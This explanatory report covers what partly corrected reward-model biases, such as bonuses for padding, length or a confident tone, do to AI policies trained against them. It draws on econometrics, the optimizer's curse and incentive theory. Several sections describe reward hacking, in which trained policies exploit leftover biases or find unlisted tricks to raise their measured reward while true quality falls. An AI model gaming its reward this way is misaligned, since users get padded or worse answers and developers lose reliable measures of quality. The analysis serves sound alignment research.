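# What Residual Reward Model Errors Do to Policies Trained Against Them

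## What is a reward model, and what does it mean to correct its errors only partly?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an AI system's answer and returns a single number, which is used as a proxy for the answer's quality. Developers need a proxy because reward training involves far more answers than people could read, and because no program can check answer quality for many requests, such as explaining a contract or writing to a landlord. So they collect a limited set of human or AI judgments, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the AI system to produce answers that score highly.

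Some of the errors in the scores follow a pattern. *BiasReducer* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that reward models can give extra points for length, formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user, whether or not the answer is correct. Developers who find such a pattern usually try to remove it, but they usually remove only some of it, and the rest stays in the scores during training. Training then pushes the AI system toward whatever the reward model overrates, so the remaining error changes the system being scored, whereas an ordinary measurement error leaves the thing being measured unchanged.

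The *true reward*, R, is what the developers want an answer to achieve, which they can only partly observe. The *measured reward*, r̂ (pronounced "r-hat"), is the reward model's score. The *policy* is the AI system in training, treated as a probability distribution over answers for each prompt. The *reference policy* is the same system before reward training starts.

### From comparisons to scores

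Most reward models learn from comparisons between answers rather than grades. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and for each prompt a contractor ranked between four and nine answers. Each ranking breaks down into pairs, so four answers give six pairs and nine give 36. The reward model was a language model with its last layer changed to return one number instead of text.

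To get from choices to numbers, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry formula of 1952, whose original purpose, as Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, recount, was to rate players or teams from the results of their matches. If answers A and B have rewards r(A) and r(B), then

probability that a labeler prefers A to B = exp(r(A)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))].

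Suppose a reward model gives A a score of 1.5 and B a score of 0.5. The formula then gives a 73% chance that a labeler picks A. The loss for this comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. An algorithm adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the total loss over all pairs as small as it can. With enough comparisons, the gap between two scores approaches the log odds that labelers prefer one answer to the other.

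Only the gap between two scores affects the predicted preference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same 73%. Comparisons therefore can't determine where zero lies, and since labelers normally compare answers to the same prompt, zero can differ from prompt to prompt. This is harmless, because Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Direct Preference Optimization* that two reward functions whose difference depends only on the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same best policy in the kind of training described below. A reward model that overrates every answer to a prompt by three points has therefore made no error for training purposes. The InstructGPT team set zero by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged zero.

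An individual answer in a reward model's training data typically appears in only one comparison. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot arena, in which 130 language models met in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. One comparison is not enough to estimate a separate score for each answer, so the reward model has to rely on features that answers share. This lets it score answers no labeler has seen, but it can also lead it to reward a feature like length when labelers preferred the longer answers for another reason.

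### Two ways to optimize against the scores

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) observes that developers usually use a reward model for either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling.

Best-of-n, the simpler method, draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest measured reward. The reference policy doesn't change, but the procedure as a whole is a new policy with its own distribution of answers. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a toy case with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse output only when all n draws produce it, so the probability falls from one half with one draw to one sixteenth with four.

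The usual measure of how far such a policy has moved is the KL divergence, K, measured in nats. It is the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, averaged over the answers that the new policy gives. Many papers give the KL divergence of best-of-n as log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 nats for n = 100. Beirami and colleagues showed that this expression is only an upper bound. In their two-output case, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, however large n is, while the expression grows without limit. The expression is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the n draws almost never repeat one, which is generally true of long text.

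Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. With nothing to hold it back, this would drive the policy toward the highest score anywhere, including strange answers unlike any that the labelers judged. Developers therefore charge the policy for its distance from the reference policy and maximize

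average r̂ − (1/λ) · K.

Here λ is the optimization strength. When λ is large, distance is cheap and the policy goes far for a higher score. (Most papers write β for 1/λ and call it the KL penalty coefficient.) This objective has an exact solution. Writing π₀ for the reference policy, x for the prompt and y for the answer, the best policy is

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(λ r̂(x, y)) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. The proof is short. With a little algebra the objective becomes a constant minus 1/λ times the KL divergence between the policy and the formula above; a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the policy can do no better than to match the formula.

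Under this formula, training reweights the answers that the reference policy already gives. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores a point higher, the higher-scoring answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other at λ = 1 and about 20 times as likely at λ = 3. An answer that the reference policy never gives keeps a probability of zero, whatever its score. Actual training runs reach this optimum only approximately, because they adjust a neural network over a finite number of steps. The formula also applies beyond reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, fits the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model, and it aims at the same optimum.

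Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so doubling every score changes nothing, whereas under the KL penalty it has exactly the effect of doubling λ. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out that editing a reward model to remove a bias generally also stretches or shrinks the scores as a whole, which makes the optimization stronger or weaker. They also note that a test that checks only whether the reward model ranks answers correctly can miss this change.

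Either method can move the policy too far from the reference policy. Past some distance, the true reward can level off, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes. It can also fall while the measured reward keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

### Noise and bias

The error of a reward model on a given answer is e = r̂ − R. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) likewise uses the term for any output on which the two rewards differ, and regards such errors as largely unavoidable. Even tasks with supposedly verifiable answers have them, because unit tests for code are always incomplete, and automatic checks of mathematics usually skip the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the result. As the paper's title suggests, not every error does damage, and whether one does depends partly on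 whether it is random or systematic.

Random error, or noise, is unrelated to the true reward or to any feature of the answer. Much of it comes from labelers. Those who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement must reflect differences in taste, but some comes from haste and guesswork. Sun and colleagues assume, plausibly, that labelers make more mistakes when two answers are closer in quality. More labels reduce the noise, but with few comparisons per answer, one answer may score 0.3 too high and another 0.2 too low, and nothing about either answer would have predicted these errors.

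Systematic error, or bias, varies predictably with some feature of the answer, and length is the standard example. Labelers who are short of time may mistake a long answer for a thorough one. Further labels from them would have the same bias, so a larger dataset would only teach the reward model to reproduce it more exactly. Bias can also arise without any mistake by a labeler. If the longer answers in the data happen to be better for some other reason, a reward for length explains the labelers' choices about as well as a reward for the real cause. Lamparth and colleagues stress that comparisons may be unable to separate a spurious feature from a relevant one, and that a larger sample does not fix this.

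Some of the bonus a reward model gives longer answers is deserved, because a longer answer may well be more complete. The bias is only the part of the bonus that exceeds what length contributes to the true reward. A developer who subtracts the whole bonus therefore biases the reward model against long answers.

### Three ways for a correction to be partial

Developers can correct a reward model by retraining it on better data, editing its internals, or subtracting a penalty from its scores. A correction by any method can fall short in several ways, sometimes all at once.

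A correction may remove only a share c of a bias, where c runs from 0 (no correction) to 1 (full correction), leaving a fraction 1 − c. Lamparth and colleagues define this operation for a reward model whose scores depend measurably on some feature. The developer estimates how many points the reward model adds per unit of the feature, multiplies that by c and by the amount of the feature in each response, and subtracts the result from the response's score. A developer may choose a c below one out of caution, since part of a length bonus may be deserved, or may remove only part of the bias by underestimating it.

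A partial correction may remove only one of several biases. *BiasReducer* describes existing methods for editing reward models as fixed corrections to a bias that someone specified in advance, so they leave unspecified biases in place. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), for example, researchers listed the tricks a policy had used to gain undeserved reward, retrained the reward model to resist them, and trained a policy against the new version. The new reward model was about as accurate on test data as the old one. The policy's measured reward again kept rising after its results on a separate benchmark, MindEval, had begun to fall, and most of the tricks behind the increase were not on the list.

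A correction may also remove a bias on the audit data, the fixed set of answers on which developers test or correct a reward model, but not on the policy's own outputs. Suppose the audit answers run from 100 to 300 words, and the reward model's undeserved bonus for length is small in that range but grows steeply beyond it. A correction fitted to these answers subtracts a small amount per word, which removes the bias on the audit data, but a policy that starts writing 600-word answers still gets most of the bonus. Lamparth and colleagues make the general point that a reward model's measured dependence on a feature is determined by both the model and the answers used to measure it. Their standard correction makes this dependence exactly zero on the audit data by construction, but it is in general not zero on the answers that the trained policy later produces.

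Some of these shortfalls are easier for a developer to notice than others. An audit that measures how much the reward depends on length will show leftover length bias. It will show a second bias only if someone also measured the feature involved, and it cannot show a bias that appears only in answers outside the audit data.

### An assistant that pads its answers

A small example lets us calculate with these ideas. An assistant answers everyday questions, such as how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge, and its answers differ in two properties. Quality, q, is how correct, clear and complete the answer is. Padding, p, is text that doesn't help the reader, such as a repeat of the question, a string of disclaimers, or a closing paragraph that repeats the opening one. The example uses padding instead of length because length is partly useful, while padding by definition is not.

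Under the reference policy, both properties follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one, independently of each other. An answer with p = 1 is thus one standard deviation more padded than usual. The true reward is quality alone, and the reward model adds b points for each unit of padding, with b greater than zero:

R = q,  r̂ = q + b·p,  e = b·p.

A correction that removes a share c of the bias leaves r̂ = q + (1 − c)·b·p, so the residual error is (1 − c)·b·p. We can represent a correction that fixes only one of several biases by adding another property, such as an unjustifiably confident tone, with its own bonus that the correction does not change. We can represent a bias that survives outside the audit data by making b larger for heavily padded answers than for the answers in the audit.

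Lamparth and colleagues use nearly the same construction, with one property that matters and two that do not. They offer it as proof that certain outcomes are possible, not as a model of real training, and the padding example should be read with the same caution. Its least realistic feature is that padding does not lower R, even though readers dislike scrolling past four paragraphs to find the number of days. In many real datasets, quality and padding are also correlated to some degree, positively or negatively. The formulas can easily be changed to include either effect, and both affect how much harm a leftover bias does.

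## What do errors in a measured outcome do to an estimate?

Economists who study what determines people's pay often know the pay only from surveys, and people misreport it. A developer with a reward model similarly can't observe the outcome of interest and has only a measure of it that contains errors. Econometricians, who develop statistical methods for economics, have worked out how such errors affect an estimate.

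Suppose a researcher wants to know how weekly pay, Y, rises with years of schooling, x. (Here x is an explanatory variable, not a prompt.) The true relationship is

Y = a + βx + ε,

where β is the slope, the extra weekly pay that goes with each year of schooling, and ε collects everything else that affects pay. The usual assumption is that ε is uncorrelated with x. The researcher sees only reported pay, Y + u, where u is the reporting error. The standard method of fitting a line, least squares, gives a slope equal to the covariance of x with the outcome, divided by the variance of x. The covariance of x with a sum is the sum of the covariances, so in a large sample the slope comes out as

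Cov(x, Y + u) / Var(x) = β + Cov(x, u) / Var(x).

The added term is the slope from regressing the error on schooling, as Bound, Brown and colleagues (1989) show in *Measurement Error in Cross-Sectional and Longitudinal Labor Market Surveys*. So the size of the errors matters less than whether they rise or fall with schooling. If everyone overstates their pay by $30, only the intercept a changes. Similarly, a reward model can overrate every answer to a prompt by the same amount without affecting training.

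### Errors that only add noise

Suppose the true slope is $50 of weekly pay per year of schooling. Schooling has a standard deviation of two years, the combined effect of everything else on weekly pay has a standard deviation of $300, and the sample has 900 workers. With accurate pay data, the standard error of the estimated slope is 300 / (2 × √900), or $5.

If the workers instead make large reporting errors, with a standard deviation of $400, that are independent of both their true pay and their schooling, the errors are classical measurement error. Their covariance with schooling is zero, so the estimate still centers on $50. The scatter around the line grows to √(300² + 400²) = $500, and the standard error to $8.33. The researcher can restore the lost precision by sampling 2,500 workers instead of 900.

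If the workers had misreported their schooling instead of their pay, the same kind of error would have pulled the slope toward zero. *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis* (Hausman, 2001) calls this the "Iron Law of Econometrics". Economists worried less about error in the outcome, and Bound and colleagues complained that most labor market studies either ignored measurement error or treated it as harmless noise.

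### Errors that follow a pattern

To test whether real errors are classical, Bound and colleagues compared what 418 workers at a large manufacturing company said in interviews with the company's detailed payroll records. They ran a second round of interviews four years later. Workers with high pay tended to understate it and workers with low pay to overstate it, a pattern called mean reversion. The researchers calculated that mean reversion alone could lead a study to understate the effect of other variables on earnings by 10 to 17%. One unionized company is a narrow sample, but the same tendency appeared when a national survey was matched with Social Security records. In a later literature review, *Measurement error in survey data*, Bound, Brown and Mathiowetz (2001) also found that errors are quite often negatively correlated with the true values.

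If workers' errors move their reported pay 15% closer to the average, the estimated slope falls from $50 to $42.50. Every other slope in the regression also falls by 15%, provided the errors depend on the explanatory variables only through true pay. The ratios between effects therefore stay the same, and an effect of zero stays at zero.

People can produce this pattern without meaning to mislead. *Bias from Classical and Other Forms of Measurement Error* (Hyslop and Imbens, 2001) considers reports that are optimal predictions of the true value. If a worker only roughly remembers last year's pay, their best guess will lean toward a typical figure, which shrinks the slope. But if the best guess already takes schooling into account, its error is uncorrelated with schooling, since otherwise schooling could have improved the guess, and the slope on schooling isn't biased. Partly for this reason,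 Hyslop and Imbens treat the information available to the person reporting as critical.

Mean reversion is also harder to notice than noise. Nalewaik (2008), in *Lack of Signal Error (LoSE) and Implications for OLS Regression*, shows that errors which remove part of the true variation from an outcome can shrink both the slope and the scatter around the line. The estimate then looks more precise than it would with accurate data.

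Errors that vary with schooling bias the estimate. Suppose reported pay exceeds true pay by an extra $10 for each additional year of schooling. The estimate now centers on $60 instead of $50. The standard error is $5 with 900 workers and 50 cents with 90,000, so a larger sample makes the researcher more confident of the wrong number. Such errors can also make schooling appear to affect pay when it doesn't. Bound and colleagues found that errors in reported earnings in their data were at times positively correlated with schooling and negatively correlated with years in the job.

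Reliability, the usual summary of data quality, is the share of a measure's variance that comes from the true quantity. Bound and Krueger put it at 0.82 for men's reported earnings and 0.92 for women's, but reliability doesn't measure whether the errors are related to schooling, so it is a poor guide to bias in the slope. In the example above, the $10 error is small relative to the spread of pay, and reported and true pay have a correlation of 0.998, yet the slope is 20% too high. With the $400 classical error, the slope is unbiased even though the correlation is only 0.62.

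### When the outcome is a yes or a no

A preference label is binary, and errors in a binary outcome cannot be classical. A mistake can only raise a true 0 or lower a true 1, so the error is negatively correlated with the truth.

The standard treatment comes from Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998), in *Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting*. Let α₀ be the probability that a true 0 becomes a 1 in the data, and α₁ the probability that a true 1 becomes a 0. If neither depends on x, then

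probability of a recorded 1 = α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁) × probability of a true 1.

The measured difference between two groups is therefore the true difference multiplied by 1 − α₀ − α₁. The three economists applied their method to a US survey that asked whether people had changed jobs. They estimated that the survey recorded 6% of those who had stayed as changers and 31% of those who had changed as stayers, which gives a factor of 0.63. If the true rates of job change in two groups were 10% and 30%, the survey would show 12.3% and 24.9%. The method requires the two error rates to add up to less than one. If they added up to one, the recorded outcome would carry no information, and if they added up to more, the measured differences would have the wrong sign.

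For binary outcomes, researchers usually fit a logit or a probit, curves that keep the predicted probability between 0 and 1. Errors in the outcome affect these models more strongly. Hausman reports simulations in which misclassifying as little as 2% of cases caused significant bias, even in large samples. A few miscoded cases can flatten the fitted curve, because the fitting procedure heavily penalizes a curve that gives an outcome a probability of one in a thousand when that outcome appears in the data.

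The Bradley-Terry formula treats the log-odds of preferring one answer to another as the gap between their scores. It accounts for labelers who disagree over close pairs, but not for a fixed rate of recording errors. If labelers record the opposite of their actual preference in 10% of comparisons, regardless of the answers, a true gap of one point produces a 68.5% preference instead of 73%, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.78. A true gap of three points becomes 1.83, and no learned gap can exceed 2.2. The answers stay in the same order, but the gaps between their scores shrink, and the largest gaps shrink the most.

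Labeling errors that depend on length are worse. Suppose labelers wrongly record the longer answer as better in 20% of the cases where they would, on reflection, prefer the shorter one, and make the opposite mistake in only 5%. When two answers are equally good, the longer one is then labeled better 57.5% of the time, and the reward model learns to give it a bonus of 0.3 points. A correction that assumes the same error rate everywhere would not remove this bonus, and it could do harm. *Misclassification in binary choice models* (Meyer and Mittag, 2017) found that wrongly restricting how misclassification varies with the explanatory variables increased the bias of every estimator it examined.

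### Are the errors in preference labels random?

A reward model takes the whole answer as input, so it can use the answer's length. By the argument about best guesses, an ideal prediction of the true reward would have no length bias on the data used to fit it. But developers train reward models to predict labels, so a pattern in the labelers' mistakes carries over into the scores.

Survey researchers have good reasons to expect patterns in these errors. Mathiowetz, Brown and Bound (2002), in *Measurement Error in Surveys of the Low-Income Population*, describe how the wording and order of questions affect answers, and how people underreport behavior that others disapprove of. They also describe a study that asked respondents how many hours they usually watched television on a weekday. Some counted the hours of other family members, and some took "watch" to mean being in the room while the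 set was on. Each respondent could have given the same answer in every interview, and the answers would still have measured different things for different respondents.

The survey format closest to a preference label is the conjoint question, in which a respondent typically chooses between two profiles, such as two candidates for office. *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments* (King, 2025) concludes that measurement error in these choices is large and biases the results if researchers ignore it. The paper draws on more than 13 surveys, with 137,785 answers from 9,472 respondents.

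In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply this tradition to reward training in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that some labels express no preference. Political scientists call such answers non-attitudes, which people with no opinion give because someone asked. Other labels reflect a preference that the rater formed on the spot from whatever the question brought to mind. Still others are artifacts of the procedure, as when a rater misreads the task. A genuine preference should be reasonably stable when the same person sees the same material again.

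Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on PRISM and PluriHarms, two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale. They looked for pairs of very similar items rated by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite reply, scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Of 44 inconsistent cases in which the prompt and the answer were identical, the researchers classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as preferences made on the spot, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. The classification took some judgment, and the proportions don't apply to all labels because these cases were selected for large disagreement.

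Evidence that rater inconsistency follows a pattern, and is not just random noise, comes from PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that averaged 13 points higher than the less consistent half's, and the correlation between a rater's inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Averaging over more raters of the same mix would not remove a difference like this. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a person who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The correlation also doesn't establish that the consistent raters are right.

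Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies persisted among raters who passed attention checks, which is evidence against inattention as the explanation. They accept that richer statistical models, with separate parameters for each rater, could account for some of the structure, but argue that a label with no preference behind it should be treated differently from one that depends on wording. They also grant that labels are probably sound where one answer is clearly better, and that nobody yet knows whether filtering raters by consistency would produce better reward models.

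A consistency check also misses differences in how raters define "helpful". If one rater takes it to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can be perfectly consistent, and the reward model will learn a mixture of the two meanings that depends on which raters the developer hired. Labor economists could compare reported pay with payroll records, but helpfulness has no comparable record. The 2026 results make it hard to treat label errors as classical, but they don't measure how strongly those errors covary with length, tone or any other feature of an answer, and that covariance determines the bias.

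### What a partial correction is worth in estimation

Let the researcher in the pay example learn that better-educated workers overstate their pay, perhaps from accurate records for some of them, and adjust the reports. If the adjustment removes a share c of the covariance between the error and schooling, the remaining bias is

(1 − c) × Cov(x, u) / Var(x).

With c = 0.8, the estimate moves from $60 to $52, and the bias falls from $10 to $2. Each further tenth of the covariance that the researcher removes reduces the bias by another dollar, with no threshold to reach first. Squared error improves even faster, because removing 80% of a bias removes 96% of its square. The share c refers to the total covariance, so if errors of opposite sign partly cancel, correcting only one of them can increase the bias. The same can happen when a researcher controls for some omitted variables and not others.

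The same holds for the assistant that pads its answers. Quality and padding are unrelated under the reference policy, so regressing the true reward on padding gives a slope of zero, while regressing the measured reward on padding gives a slope of b. After a correction, the second slope is (1 − c)·b. On a fixed set of answers, removing 80% of the padding bonus therefore removes 80% of the error in any estimate of padding's value.

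This one-for-one rule depends on the data staying fixed. The researcher's adjustment doesn't change workers' schooling or how they fill in the survey, so the covariance and the variance in the formula describe the same people before and after the adjustment.

Error rates can change once someone acts on the measurements. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) reanalyzed data on an algorithm that helped select patients for an intensive care-management program, using the cost of care as a proxy for medical need. Among patients outside the program, the proxy wrongly indicated high need in 37% of low-need cases and missed 39% of high-need cases. Among enrolled patients, the corresponding rates were 64% and 13%, probably because closer supervision leads to more spending. If 20% of patients in each group truly had high need, then by the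 formula for binary outcomes the proxy would show high need in about 69% of enrolled patients and 42% of the others. Correcting both figures with the unenrolled patients' error rates would recover the true 20% for the unenrolled group but give an impossible 132% for the enrolled group, making the false difference between them larger.

Reward training is meant to change the model's answers, so the leftover share 1 − c that a developer measured on the old answers may not hold for the new ones.

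## What happens when decisions are optimized for a mismeasured outcome?

A researcher who estimates the value of schooling only reports a number, but a city that compares job-training programs also has to choose one. It will normally choose the program with the highest estimate, so errors affect the choice. A program can rank first because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high.

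### The best of several estimates is too high

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the option with the highest estimated value will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a standard error of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so picking that option means overestimating its value by 0.85 on average. With ten such options the average overestimate is 1.54, and with 30 it is about two.

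The disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to their simulation. When the true values of three options are one standard error apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, rather than the 0.22 first reported, even though the chooser picks the best option 73% of the time.

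To see what a correction can do, suppose the city has ten programs. Their true effects on yearly earnings average $1,000, with a standard deviation of $300, and each program's estimated effect has a standard error of $400. The reliability of the estimates is 300² / (300² + 400²), or 36%. The highest of the ten estimates averages about $1,770, but the true effect of that program averages only $1,280.

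The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each estimate toward the average. Keeping 36% of the original distance turns $1,770 into $1,280, which is right on average. Smith and Winkler derived their version from a hierarchical Bayesian analysis, in which the options as a group provide information about each one. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician recalls taking the same approach in a paper that appeared a year after theirs.

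Shrinkage can also improve the choice if some estimates are more precise than others. An estimate of $1,800 with a standard error of $400 shrinks to about $1,290, while an estimate of $1,500 with a standard error of $150 shrinks only to $1,400, so the city should prefer the second program. But if all the estimates are equally precise, shrinkage leaves their order unchanged, so the city picks the same program. It gains $277 over the average, compared with the $462 it would have gained with perfect information.

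Shrinkage also requires an assumption about how the true effects are distributed. *Inference on Winners* (2024), by the economists Isaiah Andrews, Toru Kitagawa and Adam McCloskey, avoids this assumption. It develops estimates and confidence intervals that account for an option having been selected for its high estimate. The method still assumes that each estimate would be centered on the truth without that selection.

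Neither approach removes a systematic error. Suppose some programs recruit people who would have found good jobs anyway, and the evaluations count those earnings as program effects. Let this bias have a standard deviation of $300 across programs and be unrelated to their true effects. A city that knows only the sampling error will mistake variation from the bias for real differences, so it will shrink its estimates too little. It will expect its chosen program to beat the average by $475, but the program will beat it by only $238. With no sampling error, the city would not shrink its estimates, and it would expect an advantage of $653 and get $326.

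Partly correcting the bias helps a lot here. With very large samples, the bias costs the city $135 of the $462 it could have gained, but removing 80% of the bias reduces that loss to $9. As in estimation, the benefit is large because the programs stay the same however the city uses their scores.

### When people work toward the measure

Employees can change what they do once their pay depends on a measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favor of the basic skills on the test. Some teachers may also cheat. In 1989, a school in South Carolina caught a geography teacher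 giving her students answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which a test measures with some noise, and higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The teacher earns a fixed salary plus s for each point on the test. The best bonus rate is

s = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)].

B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on thinking skills. The C terms describe how the teacher's cost of effort rises, and C₁₂/C₂₂ is how much effort on thinking skills the teacher gives up for each extra unit on basic skills. In the denominator, σ² is the variance of the noise in the test and ρ is how much the teacher dislikes uncertain pay.

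Noise in the test appears only in the denominator, so it makes the best bonus smaller but never zero. The neglected task can make it zero because it appears in the numerator. If another hour of drilling is worth 3 but displaces 45 minutes of discussion worth 4 an hour, the numerator is zero, and so is the best bonus, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved a stronger result for a home contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the contractor finishes on time but not whether the work is careful, and careless work is worth nothing. The contractor doesn't mind working up to a certain number of hours and doesn't care how they are divided between speed and care. With a fixed wage, the contractor is willing to divide them as the homeowner asks. Any bonus for speed, however small, shifts all the effort to speed, and any penalty shifts it all away from speed.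 A fixed wage is therefore best, even if the contractor isn't bothered by risk.

This all-or-nothing result depends on assuming that effort moves freely between the tasks and that careless work has no value. With milder assumptions, the best bonus is usually small instead of zero. Holmstrom and Milgrom also cite studies of electronics companies, where how hard it was to measure individual sales best predicted whether a company employed its own sales force instead of using independent agents. This fits their theory, which predicts weaker bonuses for employees than for independent contractors.

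### A noisy measure and a distorted one

George Baker's 2002 article *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* uses geometry to separate the effects of noise and distortion. Each activity open to an employee adds some amount to the employer's goal and some amount to the performance measure. The first set of amounts forms a vector f, with length F, and the second forms a vector g, with length G. The angle between them is θ. If the vectors point in the same direction, the measure rewards every activity in proportion to its value. If they are at right angles, effort aimed at the measure contributes nothing to the goal.

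Suppose the employee's cost of effort on each activity is half the square of the effort. An employee who earns s per point of the measure will then put effort s·gᵢ into activity i. After subtracting the costs of effort and risk, the total value is

s · F · G · cos θ − ½s²(G² + ρσ²).

The best rate is s = F · G · cos θ / (G² + ρσ²), and at that rate the value is

½F² · cos² θ · G² / (G² + ρσ²).

The first factor, ½F², is the most that any contract could achieve. The middle factor, cos² θ, is the loss from distortion, and the last is the loss from noise. The employer can reduce the loss from noise, but not the loss from distortion, by averaging more measurements of the same kind. A closely related formula holds for a policy trained under a KL penalty.

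We can apply this to the assistant that pads its answers by treating it as an employee with two activities, quality and padding. The goal is f = (1, 0) and the measure is g = (1, (1 − c)·b). With b = 1 and no noise, the results for different values of c are:

| Share of the bias removed (c) | Angle | Best rate s | Value at the best rate | Value if s stays at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45° | 0.50 | 50% | 0% |
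| 0.5 | 27° | 0.80 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 11° | 0.96 | 96% | 96% |
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |

The values are percentages of what a perfect measure would achieve. Without any correction, an employer who knows about the distortion can still get half the value by lowering the rate, but one who keeps the rate that would suit a perfect measure gets nothing, because the effort spent on padding uses up the entire gain. If the original bias were twice as large (b = 2), keeping that rate would be worse than having no incentive, but lowering it to 0.2 would still produce 20% of the possible value. How much a partial correction helps therefore depends on how strongly the employer rewards the measure.

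A high correlation between the measure and the goal doesn't guarantee a small angle. An ice cream stand's sales and profits both rise on hot days, which the manager doesn't control. A manager paid by sales can still raise sales by selling below cost, which reduces profits. The employer needs to know how the manager's choices affect both, and the correlation in past data may be little help in predicting that.

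Baker's formula also implies that incentives should be weaker when the measure is more distorted. In *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006) model employees whose current performance also affects their careers or future targets, and find that the bonus may then need to be stronger when distortion is greater.

### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

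A well-known case of distortion without much apparent inaccuracy comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the commercial algorithm behind the data that Guerdan and colleagues later reanalyzed. Health systems use the algorithm to help choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The industry estimates that health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The algorithm uses a patient's past insurance claims, but not race, to predict the next year's medical costs, which serve as the proxy for need.

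The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for the program if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The score was close to fair as a prediction of cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they averaged 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost had to understate Black patients' needs. Possible explanations for the lower spending include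 poorer access to care, discrimination and mistrust of doctors.

To measure the effect on selection, the researchers ran a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. Black patients' share of those above the 97th percentile rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which would not be available to a real algorithm, so the 46.5% figure does not show the result of fixing the algorithm, although it is often quoted that way.

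The researchers also trained three new algorithms on the same kind of data, varying only the outcome each one predicted. The Black share of the highest-risk group was 14.1% when the outcome was total cost, 21.0% when it was the avoidable cost of emergencies and hospital stays, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The three algorithms were much more alike on ordinary measures of prediction. For example, the patients ranked highest by the cost algorithm accounted for 16.5% of all costs, while those ranked highest by the chronic-condition algorithm accounted for 12.1%.

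The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess to 7,758, so 16% of the measured bias remained (c = 0.84 in this report's terms). The correction was also partial because a count of chronic conditions is only a proxy for need and doesn't capture how severe each condition is.

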